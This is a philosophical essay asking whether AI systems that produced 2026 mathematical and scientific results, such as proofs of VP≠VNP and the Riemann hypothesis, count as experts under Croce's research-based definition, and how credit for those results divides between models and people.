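# Whether AI systems that advance research count as experts

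## What makes someone an expert on research-based accounts?

An expert, in the everyday sense, is someone who knows a field far better than most people do and whom others consult about it. Philosophers have found it hard to turn that into a definition. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Today the question belongs to social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through other people. It also matters in practice, because people have to decide whom to believe about vaccines or the climate, and whose research to fund.

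Some philosophers define an expert as anyone who is able to advance a field. AI systems now produce proofs, hypotheses and experiments. If the definition is right, and if AI systems really do advance fields, then some AI systems might be experts. How far that follows depends on the details of the definition, which came out of a long debate over competing definitions.

### Goldman's and Coady's definitions

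Much of the disagreement is with the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) set aside violinists and billiards players, whose expertise lies in performance, and asked about cognitive experts, whose expertise lies in what they know and can find out. He also distinguished being an expert from having a reputation as one. Grundmann, in *Experts*, gives the obvious examples of an unrecognised scientific genius, who is an expert without the reputation, and a successful charlatan, who has only the reputation.

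Goldman (2001) defines experts in a domain as people who have more true beliefs and/or fewer false beliefs about it than most people do. He did not think this comparison was enough, because someone who avoids a few of the many errors that nearly everybody makes about a subject is still not an expert. He therefore added that an expert must have a substantial body of true beliefs about the domain, though he admitted that this threshold is very vague.

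Goldman added that an expert can apply this stock of information to new questions, by knowing which part to consult and what to do with it, or by turning to outside instruments and databanks. On this view, expertise is partly the information someone already has and partly what they are disposed to work out, and the second part matters more here. Goldman also allowed a weak sense of "expert" that includes a person who knows the evidence and the state of opinion in a field but is largely wrong about its main questions. The strong sense excludes such a person.

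By 2018 he was starting from a different place. Michel Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* (2019), quotes the newer definition, on which an expert is someone with the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems or carry out tasks in a domain that they could not manage on their own. The expert does this by passing on special knowledge or skill. Croce calls this kind of view "novice-oriented"; novice-based is the plainer word. The definition is functional, in that it picks out experts by what they do for other people, rather as one picks out a corkscrew by what it does to corks. It therefore needs a second half, an account of what has to be going on in experts' heads for them to be able to do it. Goldman's answer was again truth: more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people. (The "and/or" of 2001 had become "and", which turns out to cause trouble.)

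David Coady, another philosopher in the novice-based camp, requires less of experts than Goldman does. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's 2012 book of the same name, quotes his definition, on which being an expert on a subject is simply having "a significantly greater store of accurate information about it than most people". Coady sets no threshold. Croce illustrates the difference with Emma, a young member of a closed community that follows a faith healer. Emma has read an introductory medical textbook, so she knows more medicine than anyone around her and could correct their beliefs about the healer's cures. She is the community's medical expert on Coady's definition, but Goldman's threshold would exclude her. Croce thinks Coady's definition is better *if* the point of experts is to help novices, because Emma plainly can help.

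The result is still odd, and one might take it as a reason to doubt the "if". Alexandra makes a related complaint, that Coady's definition is too narrow. People sometimes call a person an expert for knowing more than others, but sometimes because the person can help, or can do things most people cannot, including finding things out.

### Croce's account, step by step

Croce keeps Goldman's functional approach but changes the function to finding things out. On his research-based account (his own word is "research-oriented"), a person is an expert in a domain if and only if they have the capacity to contribute to its epistemic progress by offering true answers to the questions under dispute in it. This is the capacity condition. Croce takes it from Goldman's 2001 remark about new questions, but drops the part about how much the expert already knows.

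The account must also say what someone needs to possess to have this capacity. Croce starts with Goldman's conditions about true and false beliefs and drops the one about false beliefs, as Coady and Oliver Scholz had done before him. The easiest way to hold few false beliefs about a subject is to hold few beliefs about it. Croce imagines a convinced herbalist who suspends judgment on everything to do with conventional medical experiments, and so has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer treatment. The oncologists testing the treatment may well have several, but anyone who wanted to know about its side effects would still ask them. So having fewer false beliefs does not make someone an expert, and experts who put forward new theories may even have more false beliefs than laypeople do.

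That leaves having more true beliefs than most people. Croce argues against this with the story of Denny, a ski instructor with an extraordinary memory, whose brother Brett has to pass a licensing exam in physiology. Every candidate has a list of 10,000 multiple-choice questions, from which a computer will pick 100. Denny memorises all 10,000 with their answers. During the exam Brett sends him screenshots, and Denny sends back the answers, with five deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion. Brett scores 95% and is the only candidate that year to pass with distinction.

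Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people. He probably meets any threshold Goldman might set, and he has certainly helped a layperson with problems the layperson could not solve. Yet he is not a physiologist. Croce thinks it is unpromising to reply that Denny's beliefs are unjustified because he could not give a reason for any of them. Denny took the answers from the examiners' own list, which is a reliable source, and many epistemologists would say that he therefore knows them.

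What Denny lacks, according to Croce, is understanding, meaning a grasp of how the parts of a subject hang together. Croce takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea that understanding comes in degrees along several dimensions. Breadth is the ability to fit a belief into a wider body of beliefs about the domain. Depth is a matter of how many propositions, and how many non-trivial inferences between them, a person's network of beliefs contains. The remaining dimension, significance, is being able to see why a truth matters as well as that it is true. Croce's understanding condition is that an expert understands the domain better than most people do, on all of these dimensions. (Philosophers have other theories of understanding, and the choice among them will matter for machines.)

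In Croce's second version of the case, the exam is in algebra, and Denny learns by heart facts as well as statements about the processes, methods and skills that algebraists use. He still could not do any research in algebra, because he would not see how the pieces connect or what to do with them.

The case is a good argument against judging expertise by counting true beliefs, but a less decisive one for requiring understanding. Denny does not understand physiology, but he also cannot answer a question that is not on the list, so Goldman's 2001 requirement about new questions would already have excluded him. To show that an expert needs understanding in particular, one would want a case in which somebody answers new questions well without it.

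Croce argues directly for the understanding condition using the example of Rita Levi-Montalcini, who could advance medicine through her work in neurobiology partly because she understood human physiology much better than most people do. Croce holds that contributing to a field takes a solid grasp of how its elements relate, which problems earlier workers had to solve and which ones now need solving, and that only people with great understanding have that grasp. This seems right about neurobiologists, but it is less clear that it is right about everything that might produce a new result.

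Understanding a field is also not enough. Croce uses an example from Coady in which an outstanding scholar, who has published dozens of important articles, has a terrible car accident. She keeps her memory and still understands her field far better than most people, but she can no longer do research or take in new information. Because she can no longer advance the field, she fails the capacity condition, so on Croce's account she is no longer an expert. Expertise in this sense requires a present capacity, and past contributions are only evidence of it.

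On Croce's account, an expert needs research abilities as well as great understanding. He regards these abilities as intellectual virtues, and his list, which he does not claim is complete, includes thoroughness, perseverance, courage, self-scrutiny, creativity, open-mindedness, curiosity and autonomy. Coady would object that great understanding already shows that a person has these traits, so requiring them adds nothing. Croce answers that understanding can come from talent as well as from virtue. A talented person may understand a great deal but never use that understanding, because they lack the curiosity to ask good questions or the perseverance to stay with a project that is going badly.

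In Croce's finished account, the capacity condition is the definition of an expert, so meeting it is both necessary and sufficient for being one. Croce argues that understanding and the research abilities are each necessary for having the capacity. He denies that understanding is sufficient, and he says only that understanding and the research abilities together are "at least necessary", which leaves room for someone who has both and still cannot contribute. If something had the capacity but did not understand, Croce would have to give up either the definition or the claim that understanding is necessary.

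### Experts and epistemic authorities

Croce relies on the examples of a chemist and a grandmother to argue that advancing a field makes someone an expert and helping people does not.

Shyler, the chemist, has made and published discoveries. She has no social skills, works alone as far as her job permits, and is hopeless at explaining anything to a beginner. Croce thinks her discoveries are enough to make her an expert in chemistry, and most readers will probably agree. If so, an expert doesn't have to be able to help laypeople. A defender of the novice-based account might reply that Shyler does help them in the long run, since other people will use her results to answer laypeople's questions. Croce thinks this reply saves the account only by making "helping" so broad that it no longer names any particular ability.

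Loren, the grandmother, has only a vague and basic idea of zoology, but she explains to her grandson how fish breathe, which he knows nothing about and could not have worked out alone. Croce concludes that she meets Goldman's functional definition of an expert. She is no expert on fish, so the ability to help is not sufficient for expertise either. This is the weaker of the two cases, because Goldman's definition refers to a *variety* of problems and Loren has dealt with one. The example is easy to repair, though. If the boy had more questions and Loren read a children's encyclopedia to answer them, she would still not be an expert on fish.

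Croce calls Loren an epistemic authority for her grandson. Expertise is a standing in a field, which on his account requires understanding the field better than most people do, while authority is a relation to a particular person. Loren is presumably not an authority for her neighbours. For Croce, an authority must be more reliable on the subject than the other person and must answer that person's questions using the abilities of a good teacher, such as sensitivity to what the learner has not grasped.

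Other philosophers define epistemic authority without requiring an ability to teach. Watson (2025) says in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that A has more epistemic authority than B on a subject if A has a better view of it, even if B and everyone else refuse to accept this. Shyler is an authority on chemistry for almost everybody in this wider sense, but for hardly anybody in Croce's narrower one. The wider sense is easier to apply to machines, since a source can have a better view of a subject than the person consulting it without being good at teaching.

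Expertise and authority can also separate, more worryingly, when people misuse their competence. Watson points out that such people may still meet the criteria for expertise but no longer be authorities, and gives the example of the Olympic sports physician Larry Nassar. They still have their knowledge, but others can no longer safely rely on what they say.

A further question is how far to defer to a source, which means adopting or leaning towards a view because the source holds it. Grundmann thinks that recognising someone as an expert justifies deferring to all of that person's judgments in the field, whatever other reasons one has, but he grants that this is controversial. Croce draws a more modest practical conclusion, that a brilliant researcher who cannot teach serves society better by staying in research.

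### True answers, and who can recognise them

The capacity condition requires *true* answers, and people often can't tell which answers are true. Croce raises this difficulty for Goldman with the example that most scientists before the 1950s believed cigarettes contained no harmful chemicals. Goldman's reply was that even when it is hard to find out who has the truth, someone may still have it. Croce could give the same reply to defend his own definition, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether a particular researcher meets that definition.

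How much this matters varies by field. In mathematics, other people can check a proof line by line, but alignment research has few settled standards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment research as the technical work of ensuring that the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems stay acceptably compatible with human values, even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. It has few settled standards partly because researchers use the word "alignment" for goals that can conflict, as *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues. Another reason is that a claim of safety is a claim that certain failures will not happen, and no finite set of tests can establish that for a general-purpose system.

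Researchers also do little of the checking that they could. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and had a single coder, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 27.8%. In such a field, a researcher could meet Croce's capacity condition without anyone being able to tell, and one who fails it could keep publishing for years.

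## What have AI systems added to research, and how much of it was their own work?

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to see whether an AI system has added anything, because both people and computer programs can check a proof. In mid-2025, news reports said that models could match the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) was calling the leading systems superhuman at solving open problems. Within a few months, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens.

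It is harder to say whose results these are. A piece of research involves at least five jobs: choosing the problem, having the key idea, carrying it out in detail, checking it, and presenting it so that others can learn from it. A human mathematician may do nearly all of this alone, so people rarely separate the jobs. They are worth separating for AI research systems (models, or teams of model-driven agents, that carry out research tasks) because the division of work between people and AI varies a good deal from one result to the next.

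### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model showed that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

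OpenAI's staff chose the problem in the sense that it was in a collection of Erdős's questions they were testing the model on. The model had the idea. Erdős's own construction can be described using the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, and used Golod–Shafarevich theory, which dates from the 1960s, to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they had anything to do with points in a plane.

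People did the rest of the work. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014, while the model's proof had given no figure. In the companion paper, Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry any better. He answered "a moderated yes", because the proof suggests, though the model did not draw this conclusion, that number theory has more to offer the subject than anyone had suspected.

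### Three proofs from the autumn

By October the human share had become smaller. An OpenAI model proved Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture they can do so only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. The conjecture implies other well-known conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had already proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025.

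In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a news report on the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) writes that the key step was a new auxiliary equation, which the model constructed for the proof. According to the report, OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

Nobody had yet made the proof readable. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to understand the results. For local smoothing, the experts advised publishing straight away and letting mathematicians organise themselves. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said the result appeared well founded, though he had not yet gone through the Lean proof,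 according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), which summarises interviews by The Verge.

Two proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, usually written VP ≠ VNP, appeared in November. The conjecture concerns the permanent and the determinant, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Both are sums of products of the table's entries, and the only difference is that the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The determinant of an n-by-n table can be computed quickly, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

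As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports on his blog on theoretical computer science, the first proof came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. Since n^k is the same as exp(k log n), this equals n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3). That power keeps rising as n does, so the whole expression eventually overtakes n², n³ and every other fixed power. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker. (The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so there is still a large gap.)

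Humans contributed very little to Anthropic's proof. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Claude found the result and wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Claude is the paper's only named author. When Anthropic released the proof, Lean had checked it but no human mathematician had.

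The idea doesn't seem to have come from the obvious human source either, which is Geometric Complexity Theory. Ketan Mulmuley started this long research programme, which aimed directly at this question, but neither proof uses it. As Aaronson understood them after a day, both proofs use a difficult kind of compression and then diagonalisation, a very old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The two companies' systems found similar arguments, which might mean that people had missed a natural route, though it is too early to be confident.

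The third proof is of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, except some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If so, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they would be if each whole number x independently had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime.

Two partial results came first. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked Claude in the summer to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but in trying it raised the share of zeros that provably lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the proof and restated it in a short note for experts, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Because the staff member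 hadn't asked for this result, it is about as close as any of these results comes to a system choosing its own problem. In October, an OpenAI model excluded zeros from a quarter of the region where they could still have been (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

The full proof followed on 20 November, and accounts of it divide the credit differently. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove it. According to djbinder, Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, solved the problem "working with internal Claude models". Both accounts could describe the same events, but Aaronson credits the models with the proof and Alpöge with setting the task, while djbinder credits Alpöge with the solution.

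The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. Noah Snyder, commenting on his post, linked to an announcement suggesting that a human may have proved the hypothesis months earlier, in a proof with about 2% as many pages. If so, the models might lose credit for proving it first, but they would still get credit for finding a proof.

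### Results with more human work in them

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that finds one without random choices and in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method missed linear time by a factor that grows so slowly that it is almost constant. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song achieved linear time. Aaronson quotes their statement that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

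This paper is more conventional than Anthropic's because it has human authors who can answer questions about the proof. But if the statement is accurate, the key idea was as much the system's as it was with VP ≠ VNP. The two cases differ in who did the checking and the writing up.

In biology, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude can design binders, which are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target molecule to block it, activate it or deliver something to it. Claude does this by running specialised open-source models, some that propose proteins and others that predict their structure. Anthropic let it spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. Claude also rewrote the code of more than 30 such models in under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average.

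In protein design, the system does work that a skilled designer would otherwise do, such as choosing among models and deciding what to try next. But much of the knowledge about proteins is in models that other researchers built and trained. No software can check a protein design the way Lean checks a proof, so someone has to make the molecule and see whether it binds. Anthropic and its partner Adaptyv Bio are paying for laboratory tests of over 5,000 designs in a public competition.

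| Result (2026) | Chose the problem | Had the key idea | Carried it out | Checked it | Made it readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | OpenAI staff, from Erdős's questions | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model | Outside mathematicians | Outside mathematicians |
| Local smoothing | OpenAI, presumably; Sogge posed it | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model | Lean | Left to mathematicians |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic's proof) | Anthropic, presumably; Valiant posed it | Claude | Claude | Lean | Claude, with help from staff |
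| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, presumably; Riemann posed it | Claude models; Alpöge's share is unclear | Claude models; Alpöge's share is unclear | Lean | Nobody yet |
| Minimum spanning trees | The three authors, presumably | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, then the authors | The authors | The authors |
| Protein binders | Anthropic, presumably | Claude, drawing on specialised models | Specialised models that Claude ran | A laboratory has to | Matters less, if the protein works |

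### How often the systems succeed

Famous successes don't show how many attempts failed. The best source for that is OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. It completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the original 4,000, and solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

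Six per cent is a good rate for problems that human mathematicians had left open, and most mathematicians would be happy to solve one of them in a career. Each result took only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. But if a model produces many wrong proofs for each right one, someone has to find the right one, and without Lean that person would be doing a large part of the research. Lean removes most of this work, though a person should still confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. This can be quick, since the statement for October's result on the zeta function is nine lines long.

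The prompt behind one successful proof, which OpenAI published earlier in 2026, was more management than mathematics. It told the model to divide its work among as many as 64 agents, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that a single prompt to a single agent was enough for most of the October results, which would leave very little room for a hidden human idea. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the others.

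The systems are less impressive at ordinary research inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes the intern's successors will include automated alignment researchers. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on the "jagged frontier", measured the performance of the company's agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for running trained models.

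Systems that can settle century-old conjectures still fail at more than half of the jobs that take a researcher an afternoon. This may be partly because a famous conjecture comes with an exact statement and, now, an automatic check, while laboratory work depends on a lot of context that nobody has written down. Longer tasks also involved more human help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did little high-level planning. According to OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

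### Disputes over credit

Some of the complaints from mathematicians are about citation. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says that she and others recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the AI had not credited. She adds that this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of those results. OpenAI seems to accept at least some of the criticism, since its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and clearer exposition in future releases.

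A more basic doubt is whether the ideas are new at all. In August, Schneier (2026) sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples, which refute something people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques (*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*). The part about counterexamples was soon out of date. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and all three autumn proofs described above establish something that mathematicians had believed.

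The point about known techniques is stronger. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls at least at a certain rate as the number of copies grows, and he suspected that it falls much faster. An OpenAI model proved this. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that its proof starts where his paper left off and overcomes the limits of his approach with tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew between them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different October problems, but he still called the solutions "deeply creative".

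Mathematicians constantly borrow one another's methods, and the hard part is often seeing that a trick from one field solves a problem in another. The systems have also produced new ideas. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says, roughly, that for many problems even finding a good approximate answer is hard. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that her husband published on *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026), she describes the model's central construction as completely new and bizarre. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed another AI model to read it.

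Other objections are about who gets to work on a problem. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that, hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao warned, in a passage Willison (2026) quoted the next day, that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that people will stop sharing promising ideas. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics went further and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, dismisses this complaint by imagining G. H. Hardy asking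 Ramanujan who had wanted all those strange identities.

Tao's worry seems to deserve more attention than the association's, because it concerns the supply of ideas that both people and AI systems draw on. But neither is a reason to think that the systems didn't produce the proofs.

### Whose contribution is it?

One way to test whether a contribution belongs to the system is to see whether different people get the same result with it. Something close to this happened in quantum cryptography. Scientific American reports that on a single day in 2026, Seyoon Ragavan submitted a paper proving a result, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted another proving the same one. Both papers credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. If different people can get the same theorem from the same model, the idea probably did not depend on something only one of them could contribute.

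Comparing models is another way to judge how much the AI contributed. About a month before OpenAI's proof, Yuen tried an earlier model, GPT-5.5, on his own problem, and it made little progress. He knew the problem as well as anybody, so a lack of human insight probably wasn't the reason. OpenAI may have spent far more on computing or used better prompts, but the comparison suggests that the better result came mostly from the newer model.

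The systems did not choose their problems, but they can still get credit for solving them. Doctoral students often get a problem from a supervisor and still get credit for the proof. Posing a good problem is also an intellectual contribution, and Sogge, Valiant and Riemann deserve credit for seeing what was worth asking. Telling a model to try the Riemann hypothesis hardly counts as one. So far, the systems have had little part in deciding what direction mathematics should take.

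Checking is not much of an obstacle either, since human authors also rely on referees, and in the autumn cases the referee was a program. The last of the five jobs gives the strongest reason to hesitate. A proof that nobody has understood already counts as a contribution to mathematics if all that's required is a true answer to an open question. But if a contribution must also improve other mathematicians' understanding, then Moshkovitz and everyone else now working through these papers are supplying part of it.

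If producing a true answer is enough for credit, the proof of VP ≠ VNP is about as much Claude's own work as most theorems are their authors', and the idea behind the spanning-tree method is GPT-6.2 Astra's. It is harder to say whose work the Riemann proof is until we know more about what Alpöge did beyond setting the task. The protein binders are a joint product in any case, because Claude could not have designed them this way without the specialised models that other people had built.

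## Do AI systems meet the research-based definition?

To meet Croce's capacity condition, something must be able to advance a field by giving true answers to its disputed questions. In mathematics, at least, there is little doubt that the AI systems' answers are true. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that by the day after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, independent mathematicians had run several Lean proof-checkers over it and found every step valid. Lean has had bugs, including some that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. But Aaronson pointed out on the day of the announcement that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, whereas people had retracted several without one.

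A true answer may not always count as progress. When Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof for human readers, it ran past 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop" in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But mathematicians had already proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption, even though none of them can follow the proof. Croce's wording also favours the systems, since it doesn't require explanations.

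So some AI systems seem to have the capacity. But Croce also argues that nobody could have it without understanding the field better than most people do.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Anyone who takes both Croce and the recent proofs seriously may end up holding three claims:

1. Anything with the capacity to advance a field understands that field better than most people do.
2. Some AI research systems have the capacity to advance a field.
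3. Those systems do not understand the field better than most people do.

Philosophers call this an inconsistent triad because any two of the claims imply that the third is false. Rejecting any one of them resolves the inconsistency, but each choice has a drawback.

One could answer that the systems do understand. Croce compares the expert with most people, who understand nothing about the complexity of the permanent, so a system that understood the subject as well as an average graduate student would pass. Anyone who thinks the systems fail must therefore think that they hardly understand the subject at all. But anyone who says they pass needs some evidence besides the proofs. If understanding is just the ability to prove theorems, then saying that the capacity requires understanding is true but empty, and it no longer explains what Denny, Croce's memoriser, was missing.

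Anyone who denies that the systems have the capacity needs another explanation for the proofs, such as luck, blind search or hidden human work. That explanation must not also disqualify human mathematicians, who try many things that fail and borrow most of their methods.

The remaining option is to say the capacity doesn't require understanding. Croce's definition could then stay as it is, but experts might include things that understand nothing, which is not what most people want from an expert. One could add understanding to the definition as a separate requirement, but then making discoveries would no longer be enough to make someone an expert. Croce's case against the novice-based account depends on discoveries being enough in the case of Shyler, the chemist who can't explain anything to beginners.

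In *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, Croce drops the understanding condition for research teams because it is hard to say what it would mean for a group to understand something. On this account, a group is an expert if it has more true beliefs about the field than most others do and also has the research abilities. Someone who has learned a field by heart doesn't count as an expert, because they lack those abilities. So even on Croce's own view, Denny's case doesn't force anyone to require understanding. And if the difficulty of applying the condition to groups is a good reason to leave it out, the same reason seems to apply to machines.

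### Does the capacity require understanding?

Croce defends the understanding condition by arguing that contributing to a field takes a solid grasp of it, which only people with great understanding have. He supports this with the example of Rita Levi-Montalcini and whatever readers know about other researchers, all of whom are human.

We can coherently describe something that answers new questions without understanding them, so the link between the two doesn't follow from what "capacity" and "understanding" mean. It may instead be a fact about people. For example, a short program could write out every possible Lean proof in order of length and check each one. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of every statement that has one, and so would advance mathematics without understanding any of it.

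A defender of Croce can reply that researchers have limited time, and that understanding is the only way to find answers fast enough. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about which methods work, so reflecting on the word "expert" can't settle it. People would once have said something similar about chess, since every player of grandmaster strength understood the game. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second.

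The defender might also mean something weaker by "grasp". Perhaps anything that solves new problems efficiently must keep track of which facts bear on which, and perhaps that is all the grasp a contributor needs. This requirement looks much safer, but it is also much harder to argue that AI systems don't meet it. Croce's argument therefore seems to require either a demanding kind of grasp, which perhaps only human researchers need, or an undemanding kind, which AI systems may already have.

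Part of this understanding may also belong to a person rather than the AI system. Croce includes in it knowing which questions need an answer, which a human researcher working alone has to know. An AI system usually gets its question from a person, so it can contribute an answer without knowing why anybody wanted one.

Denny is a poor analogy for such a system. He could answer the examiners' questions only because they had written the answers down, whereas nobody had written down a proof of VP ≠ VNP. AI systems may have memorised methods as well as facts, as Denny does in the algebra version of the story. But they have also been good at connecting the pieces, as in OpenAI's unit distance proof, and Denny still can't do that. His case does give a reason to be wary of exam results. If the answers were in a system's training data, a high score is no better evidence of a capacity to do research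 than Brett's distinction was.

Shyler's case supports the argument that AI systems are experts, because if she is an expert however badly she explains her discoveries, the systems' notoriously bad explanations don't count against them either. It is unclear how much more the case shows. Readers naturally assume that Shyler understands chemistry, because human chemists who make discoveries do, and Croce himself later says that she advances the field *through* her understanding. If she turned out to have no understanding of chemistry, some people would still call her an expert and others would want a different word.

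### Luck, search and telescopes

A capacity requires more than a single success. Similarly, *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* (2018) counts someone who provides a service as an expert only if that person is currently *disposed* to do the job adequately. A disposition shows itself across many occasions, including future ones. Three awkward cases help show what else a disposition involves.

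The first is an amateur. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a real one, Liam Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics. In April 2026 he gave GPT-5.4 Pro a question of Erdős's about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. A set's score is the sum of 1/(a ln a) over every number a in it. Erdős guessed that the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved a related conjecture of Erdős's in 2022 but got stuck on this one. Price knew none of this history and got a proof with a single prompt.

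Price has offered a true answer to an open question, and with a ChatGPT subscription he can probably offer more. On a literal reading of the capacity condition, he is an expert, and so is anyone else with a subscription. Croce would exclude him because he lacks understanding. Someone who has dropped that requirement needs another reason, and the obvious one is that the capacity to find the proof belongs to the model, which Price only has access to. The model would probably have found the proof if someone else had sent the prompt, whereas a much weaker model probably wouldn't have found it even if Price had sent the same prompt.

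A single proof could be luck, but OpenAI's October release covered hundreds of problems, too many for luck to explain. The company's model failed on most of the problems it tried, but having a capacity doesn't require succeeding most of the time, just as a goalkeeper who saves one penalty in five has the capacity to save penalties.

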